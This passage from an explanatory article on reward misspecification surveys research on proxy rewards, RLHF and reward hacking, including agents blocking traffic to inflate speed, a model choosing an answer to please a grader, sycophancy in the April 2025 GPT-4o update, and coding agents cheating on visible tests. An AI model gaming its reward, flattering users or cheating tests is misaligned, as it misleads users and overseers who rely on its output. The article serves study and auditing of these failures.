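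The theorem is little help in estimating harm, because a hackable proxy may be safe in practice. With a coin weight of 0.1, the ten-hour agent loses nothing. Yet foraging for exactly 2.4 hours earns more proxy reward than choosing at random between ten hours and none (2.31 against an average of 2.08), and less true value (1.55 against 1.58). This makes the proxy hackable, though an agent that maximises it would choose neither policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to come across, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

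### Features the proxy leaves out

Leaving a component out of the reward function is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how bad this can get when everything a person values draws on shared resources. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot keep increasing one attribute without eventually reducing another. The proxy reward function counts only some of the attributes.

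They first proved that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could still raise a rewarded attribute by lowering an omitted one a little more.

Their example is a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, none can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the rewarded pair.

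| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy looks like a success for the first half of this process, but by the end the person is worse off than before the system started.

In this example, the floor of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the floor is low. True utility then falls below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for instance, when some technical requirements are met and each attribute becomes steadily less valuable compared with the resources that more of it would use up. The theorem assumes that the agent optimises the proxy completely and that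 the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for resources. An agent that can earn its reward without taking resources from an omitted attribute has no reason to reduce that attribute.

A weight that is too low can be much less dangerous than a missing one. In the ten-hour example, the agent always does some foraging, however high the coin weight, because the first few minutes of foraging are worth so much. With a foraging weight of zero, it would spend all ten hours on coins. So if a resource becomes far more valuable as it runs out, including it in the reward, even with a rough weight, may prevent the worst outcome.

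### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explained the same rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, so the difference between two reward functions can be measured as an angle. An angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

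In a two-dimensional example, an agent divides its day between foraging, collecting coins and doing nothing. A full day of foraging is truly worth 1 and a full day of collecting coins is worth 0, but under the proxy they are worth 1 and 2. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is about 63°. The agent starts by spending 20% of its day foraging, 20% collecting coins and 60% doing nothing.

1. The agent changes its behaviour in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest, adding two minutes of coins for each minute of food. It continues until it has no idle time left, at 40% food and 60% coins. The true reward has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.
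2. The agent can now add coins only by giving up food. It continues until it collects coins all day, and the true reward falls to 0.

The fall begins when training reaches the edge of what is possible. Training then has to move along that edge, and the direction that raises the proxy may lower the true reward. A smaller angle makes this less likely. In this example, the outcome depends on whether the coin weight is above 1. At 0.9, training would end with the agent foraging all day, and at 1.1 with it collecting coins all day. Returns are constant here, so a tiny change in the weight can completely change the agent's behaviour. The ten-hour agent shifted gradually because its foraging had diminishing returns.

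Karwowski and colleagues also proved that a test can show when an improvement in the proxy can be trusted. The test requires knowing that the angle is at most some value θ. When training moves from one policy to another, the gain in proxy reward is divided by the distance between the two policies in this space. If the result is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction, the true reward cannot have fallen. In the example, the cut-off is 2, so the first stage passes with a gain of 2.24 per unit of distance, and the second fails with 0.71. A designer can use this test to decide when to stop training, but if θ is set below the actual angle, the designer may trust an improvement that lowers the true reward.

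To see how common such falls are, the researchers generated small grids, trees and random environments, along with proxies that mixed the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends heavily on how they chose the proxies, so it isn't a forecast for any real agent. It also excludes cases where the true reward climbs to a mediocre level and stays there, which is still a loss.

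Wrong weights did less harm to short-sighted agents in these experiments, probably because looking ahead makes an agent better at pursuing a faulty reward. The Ents were a different case because their reward included a penalty for early death.

### Comparing the agent with a known way of behaving

Most designers don't know the angle between their proxy and the true reward. They usually chose the proxy because it correlated with what they wanted in the behaviour they had seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this correlation. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions produced by a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it can earn less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward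 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because the two are correlated when humans drive. But a system that maximises average speed learns to block the slip road onto a motorway. The cars already on the motorway then move freely, while those on the slip road never arrive.

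The choice of reference policy determines what counts as hacking. With a coin weight of 0.25, the ten-hour agent forages for four hours and gets a true value of 2. That is an improvement over a reference policy that forages for three hours and gets 1.73, but it is hacking if the reference policy forages for five hours and gets 2.24. Either way, the agent is 37% below the best it could do, so an auditor who wants to measure the full harm of a wrong weight also needs an estimate of the best policy.

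Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved into situations that are rare under the reference policy. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up a fifth of the reference policy's time, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 4, and if those situations took up a tenth, it is 9.

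Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has gone up by 1.5 standard deviations. When χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. When χ² is 9, the formula gives −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in proxy reward is good news in the first case and uninformative in the second. (Keeping an agent near its reference policy is also a remedy.)

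The theorem does not cover a policy that enters situations the reference policy never meets, because the correlation provides no evidence about them. A negative result means the guarantee no longer holds, but it does not predict harm.

### Experiments with more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first systematic experiments on these failures. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments: simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and insulin treatment for diabetes, plus the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies had the right components with the wrong weights. Others used the wrong measure of what the designer wanted, or measured the right thing in too few places. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and recorded how the true reward changed with network size.

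| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Too narrow | Yes | Yes |
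| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

Wrong weights lowered the true reward in only one case out of four, compared with four out of five for the other faults. This is what we would expect if weights have thresholds below which errors do no harm. But nine proxies are few, and the categories are debatable. Ignoring political cost amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and counting that case as a wrong weight would make the tally two out of five. A "no" in the table also means only that larger networks did not lower the true reward. In Riverraid, when the researchers trained an agent for longer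 on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward first rose and then fell.

Making agents more capable in other ways had similar effects. When a traffic agent had finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. When more infection testing gave the epidemic agent better information, its true reward dropped slightly.

The sudden shifts are the most worrying result for anyone who tests a small agent before building a large one. Small networks that controlled a car joining a motorway learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which raised the average speed. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, when few people were visibly ill. That kept both infections and restrictions low on average,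 but caused political harm that the proxy did not measure. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller agents is not enough to predict such changes.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even in agents whose true reward had dropped.

One of the nine failures depends on whose objective counts as the true one. In the insulin experiment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger network reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment costs more overall if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulation, but they treated health as the true objective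 and made the proxy favour cheap treatment.

Their experiments give a better idea of how large the harm can be. They used three of Pan and colleagues' environments and added two others. In one of the added environments, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. In the other, a language model trains on a reward model that has learned to imitate human ratings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

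| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Training on the proxy alone made traffic about 25 times worse than the reference policy, and insulin treatment about eight times worse, as measured by the true reward. The researchers picked environments where they expected reward hacking, so the table is evidence of how severe it can be, not how often it happens. For the language model, the "true" reward was only a larger, more reliable rating model.

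### How much a designer would have to specify

Pan and colleagues' agents did more damage as they became more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy perfectly. The rewards they consider depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

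Under one definition, a result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the best result available from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The second is the result of perfectly pursuing a goal unrelated to the true reward. A superintelligent robot with a random goal could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, which is likely to be far worse than lying on the floor.

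Their main theorem is a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. We divide by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The proxy therefore has to contain a long list of good outcomes instead of just one, and the list gets longer as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable.

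Suppose the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal scores one in a million by the formula's measure. D is then about 9 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least nine million bits. That is only about a megabyte of data, but a person choosing between two options supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least nine million choices.

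Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one, and it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare. That may be true of raw computer logs, because nearly every possible sequence of data is noise. Yet a short rule could exclude most of the noise, and the theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about another's.

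Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which lets outcomes fall into groups whose members all have the same reward. They argue that p can still be tiny in that case, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The argument is still weakest on how far real preferences generalise from one situation to another, and they leave a fuller treatment of that question to future work.

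Their third theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy that, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the untrained baseline. This fits the ten-hour example, in which the same coin weight was harmless with ten hours to spend but harmful with 40. The less encouraging theorems also apply only to a proxy that stays fixed. They don't cover a designer who corrects the reward as the agent acts, or an agent that has finished training and is no longer explicitly maximising anything.

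### Does the agent pursue its reward at all?

These worst cases depend on the agent finding the policies that earn the most proxy reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that we shouldn't expect this, because a trained agent is generally not trying to get reward. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, since nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself.

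Turner thinks mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't show how a real agent will behave, because they assume that the agent explores everything. If people learned that way, they would all end up travelling across the world to take cocaine. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner later limited the argument to agents that learn their policies directly from experience, without planning. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent like the one Sorg, Singh and Lewis built, which uses its reward weights to evaluate plans. Critics replied more broadly that if an agent understands its situation well, choosing whatever earns reward will often outperform simply trying to do the task, so training should favour pursuing reward. They added that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to care about the task instead of the reward only if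 doing the task and earning reward almost always required the same actions in training.

There is now some evidence that some agents respond to what they believe will earn reward. OpenAI asked a model from late in its training for a random odd number, and included in the prompt what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. OpenAI doesn't consider such tests reliable, because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, so its researchers train copies of the model on invented documents that present a claim about the grader as fact, and check whether the copies behave differently.

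Several motives could produce behaviour like this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an agent that wants reward, one with a mixture of learned habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make related motives plausible, such as wanting to influence how the AI behaves once people are using it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses o3, an OpenAI model whose reasoning late in training often led readers to conclude that it simply wanted reward, but the paper's verdict is "we can't tell what it is".

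An agent's motive matters less than it might seem when estimating harm. The guarantees that Karwowski and Laidlaw and their colleagues proved apply to any policy, whatever produced it. An agent can also exploit a faulty reward out of habit, and Turner has since pointed out that the essay was never a prediction that agents wouldn't.

The objection is stronger against estimates that assume perfect optimisation. With a coin weight of 0.5, the formula predicts that the ten-hour agent will lose 68%. But if the agent has never picked up a coin, its actual loss may be zero, and could stay there until it happens to try one. An auditor can measure both figures by testing the agent as it is, then testing a copy that has been trained where it is sure to encounter coins.

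## Learning the weights from people's choices and ratings

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare answers and then infer a reward function from their choices, because it is hard to specify how much a correct answer should count compared with a polite one. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's choices as its main evidence about the true objective and does not measure fitness itself, so a habit or mistake in those choices can become a reward weight.

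### From comparisons to a reward

Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the usual form of the method in 2017, using agents that played video games and controlled simulated robots. For a language model, it has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this for thousands of prompts.
2. The developers train a reward model, a second neural network that gives each answer a number, to predict these choices.
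3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

Step 2 needs an assumption about how reward relates to choice. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and people should pick A 73% of the time. They should pick A half the time if the rewards are equal, and 95% of the time if A's reward is higher by 3.

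*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how a typical reward model computes r. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of features, multiplies each by a learned number, and adds up the results. These numbers are reward weights, but nobody has chosen or named the features they apply to.

Suppose there were only two features, whether an answer is correct and whether it agrees with the user. On questions of opinion, where neither answer is correct, people pick the one that agrees with the user 75% of the time, so the formula gives agreement a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. When the correct answer contradicts the user and the wrong one agrees, people pick the correct one 60% of the time. The weight on correctness must therefore be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the weight on agreement, or 1.50.

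Although correctness has the larger weight, these weights overvalue agreement if the designers care only about correctness. Suppose the language model assigns probability p to the user being wrong. Contradicting the user earns an average reward of 1.50p, and agreeing earns 1.10 + 1.50(1 − p). Contradicting therefore earns more only when p is above about 87%, whereas the threshold should be 50%.

In step 3, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model as it was before this training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

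average learned reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to each answer. A small λ (lambda) lets training optimize the learned reward more strongly.

### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something because of what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case a helpful assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

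They devised their main example, the stepping-stone problem described earlier, to show how little confusion it takes. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to a waiting area with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε (epsilon). With M = 20 and an average round trip of 100 steps, the agent earns 0.19 per step by making the trip and −1 by staying on the stone, which is the worst result possible.

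The stone has a high value despite its negative reward, because the goal is one step away. Measured from the waiting area, the stone's value is 18.62 and the goal's is 19.81. Marklund and colleagues describe a proxy that confuses means with ends as a mixture:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The table shows the effect of β (beta), the degree of confusion, in this example.

| β | Proxy reward per step for staying on the stone | Proxy reward per step for making the trip | True reward per step for the policy the proxy favours |
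|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.62 | 0.38 | −1 |

The switch happens at a β of about 6%. If the goal is worth 200 and the trip takes 1,000 steps, it happens at 0.6%. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

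They also proved that the standard way of learning a reward can produce complete confusion. Suppose a person watches two clips that start in the waiting area. In one the agent stays there, and in the other it reaches the stone. The formula predicts that a person judging only by reward would pick the stone 27% of the time. But a person who knows that the goal comes next will pick the stone almost every time. The reward model has no other way to fit this choice, so it gives the stone a high reward.

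With unlimited data from one-step comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the 100-step example, an agent that optimises this reward will stay on the stone whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward is then a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this error. In such an environment, states with high reward are hard to visit often, and some states with high value but low reward are easy to visit repeatedly. An auditor can look for both properties before training.

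In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. Since a cured patient would provide no more of these successes, the most rewarding policy could be to repeat the first exercise forever.

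The proof that slight confusion is disastrous covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real cases. A model that gets one rating for one complete answer also has fewer chances to loop than an agent in a long interaction. Some ways of rewarding progress are safe. If the learned reward measured how much worse an action is than the best one available, the agent would be penalized for every step it stayed on the stone, and the best policy would still earn the most reward. In a 2024 study, Bradley Knox and colleagues found that agents still did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

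### Features that raters happen to favour

A reward model can also learn to reward features that have little to do with quality, the best known of which is length. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewarding a language model only for longer answers worked about as well as using a learned reward model. This suggests that the reward model had learned little beyond length.

Persuasiveness is harder to deal with than length, which a designer can penalize by counting words. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that RLHF can make models more convincing, so that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often. These errors affect the ratings themselves, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not expose them.

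A developer may not notice for months that a learned reward favours some feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of responses. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

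OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and kept the habit. A wrong weight can therefore keep influencing models through the data it helped produce, even after developers remove it.

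### How quality rises and then falls

Joshua Gans's *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a small error in a learned reward can grow during training. In its example, the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that raters happened to favour, and the model has three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
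|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the learned reward correlates well with true acceptability (0.88) because the bad third answer is rare, but that answer has the highest reward. With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gans gives an average acceptability of 0.743 before training and a limit of 0.4 as λ approaches zero. The policy formula gives the values in between.

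| λ | Probability of answer 3 | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Gentle optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first, but stronger optimisation replaces the first with the third. Gaining the last 0.02 of learned reward reduces acceptability by more than half.

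Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's scores rose and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Increasing the size of the smaller models or training them on more comparison data reduced the problem.

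Later experiments found related damage but did not trace the whole curve. For example, the true reward of Laidlaw and colleagues' language model fell when it trained on the proxy alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an openly published training recipe, reports that answers grew longer in earlier stages of training without becoming correspondingly more useful. Its developers therefore added a penalty proportional to length in the RLHF stage, in effect a negative reward weight. They also found that training on one unfiltered set of prompts noticeably weakened the model's coding, which the reward model was not meant to measure.

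A better reward model can delay the decline. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to resist inputs designed to fool them. Language models trained with these reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. That judge may miss some of the same flaws as the reward models, so human comparisons would be stronger evidence.

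### Ratings that go out of date

A learned weight can become wrong even if every rating was sensible when people gave it. Suppose raters compare answers to easy questions, where confident answers are usually right. A reward model that cannot check the facts may learn to reward confidence instead of accuracy. If users then ask harder questions, where confident answers are often wrong, it will still reward confidence just as much. Gans argues more generally that optimisation becomes more dangerous when the relationship between quality and a spurious feature changes after people give their ratings.

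People may also weigh the same qualities differently. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on caution, A scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.59. With the weights reversed, B scores higher, 0.71 to 0.48. A model heavily optimized for the first weights will nearly always give answer A, even to people who would prefer B.

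Gans proves that when the best answer depends on the weights and training is strong enough, it is better to keep the original model, and choose among its answers once the weights are known, than to build the weights into the model. The proof assumes that the original model can produce the best answer and that the system can find it. Gans accepts that building the weights in may work better when there is time to generate only a few answers.

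### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of a new reward signal upsetting the balance between existing ones is an update OpenAI released to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

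- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

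Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as putting heavier weights on user satisfaction. But a developer can weaken a component without changing its weight, because only the proportions between weights matter. In the two-feature example, correctness had a weight of 1.50 and agreement 1.10, so a model that was certain the user was wrong would still say so. If a thumbs-up signal adds 0.5 for agreement, correctness still has a weight of 1.50 but agreement is now worth 1.60, so the model agrees even when it is certain the user is wrong.

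This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the results of retraining without the new signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, so those tests would not have predicted their combined effect.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Those results could not have shown whether the update was sycophantic, because they came from the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

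OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics looked good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if people eventually tire of flattery, but otherwise long-term satisfaction will favour flattery just as thumbs-up ratings do.

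### Changing the weights during training

OpenAI's reward weights went wrong between one version and the next. Some newer methods adjust the weights continually while a language model trains, mainly because models learn some reward components much faster than others.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve mathematics problems using three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. At each step, their main method calculates an influence I for each component. This is large if there is still a lot to learn from the component, or if learning it also improves the others. The new weight is

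θ ← θ × e^(c × I)

where c sets the size of the step, and the method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose all three weights start at 0.33, c is 1, and the influences are 0.66 for accuracy, 0.55 for clarity and 0.09 for conciseness. After one step, the weights are 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23.

In the experiments, the conciseness weight quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the accuracy weight. The answers still became shorter. With one training algorithm, they averaged 650 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 831 to 861 for three sets of fixed weights. Accuracy was 83.6%, equal to the best of the three, and clarity was higher. With a second algorithm, accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights. With a third, answers were shorter and clearer, but accuracy was one percentage point lower. On average, the method needed about six fewer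 training steps out of 70.

Conciseness lost weight because the model learned it quickly, not because short answers had become less desirable. As with the Ents, an auditor could not infer from the final weights what the designers wanted.

Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the weights fixed and multiplying the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which was larger when training found a better combination of the three objectives. This method gave mixed results and took slightly longer with two of the three algorithms. Neither method helped much with two other models, for which shorter answers were consistently less accurate, so somebody still has to decide which objective matters more when they conflict.

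Calculating influence is also slow. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that it lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%. Their own method adds less than 3%. It sets each weight in proportion to the component's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores in the current batch of answers divided by their average. When nearly all answers score about the same, the remaining differences are probably noise, so the weight falls.

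The gains were small. He and colleagues compared their method with equal fixed weights on a test of how well models use software tools. With the most common training algorithm, their method raised a smaller model's score from 32.55% to 33.53% and a larger model's from 36.27% to 36.35%. Lu and colleagues' method scored 35.60% with the larger model, worse than fixed weights. On a summarisation task, He and colleagues' method raised the score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20, but the same language model scored the summaries in training and in the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model tends to score highly.

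Reducing the weight of a component that rarely varies is risky if the rare exceptions are serious. Suppose each answer in a batch gets 0 or 1 for safety and for style, and 99% get 1 for safety while half get 1 for style. The coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 1, so safety gets a weight of 0.09 and style gets 0.91. An unsafe answer with good style would then score higher than a safe answer with bad style. He and colleagues allow designers to multiply each weight by a fixed priority, which could prevent this if the designers anticipate the problem. They tested the method with only two rewards at a time.

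These methods respond to how learning is going and do not check whether a component is worth learning. If a thumbs-up reward favours flattery, and flattery is easy to improve and also raises other scores, Lu and colleagues' rule would increase that reward's weight. Hu and colleagues' method, by contrast, could reverse a harmful bonus because it also had the true reward.

*IR³* (2026) proposes adjusting a penalty weight in response to an estimate of harm. The method first divides a learned reward into a clean part and a part that the researchers associate with reward hacking. During further training, it subtracts the hacking part multiplied by the penalty weight, which rises when the average hacking score exceeds a chosen ceiling and falls when the score is back below it. The method can only penalise what the researchers have put in the hacking part. If they mistake agreement with the user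 for helpfulness and leave it in the clean part, the model will keep earning reward for it.

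## Detecting weights that have drifted from the objective

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without a test that measured sycophancy. To catch such an error earlier, an auditor can start with records that developers usually keep, then move on to tests that need new experiments or training.

### Plot the proxy reward against a separate measure

At regular points in training, the auditor records the proxy reward and a measure of fitness that is not used in training. For the Ents, these could be the average reward and births minus deaths. Both normally rise at first. If the proxy keeps rising while the fitness measure levels off or falls, the weights may have drifted from the objective.

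Replacing the plot with a single correlation can hide a drop in true reward. Pan and colleagues found strong correlations even after the true reward had dropped, but these came from 30 episodes of a single policy, so they only compare that policy's good episodes with its bad ones. Suppose an agent's true reward used to vary between 8 and 12 and now varies between 3 and 7. If the proxy rises and falls with it in both periods, both correlations are high.

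For a coding agent, hidden tests can serve as the separate measure. A solution that passes the tests the agent can see but fails the hidden ones is suspicious. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, found that agents sometimes cheat and still fail the visible tests, so an auditor who examines only solutions that pass the visible tests will miss those cases.

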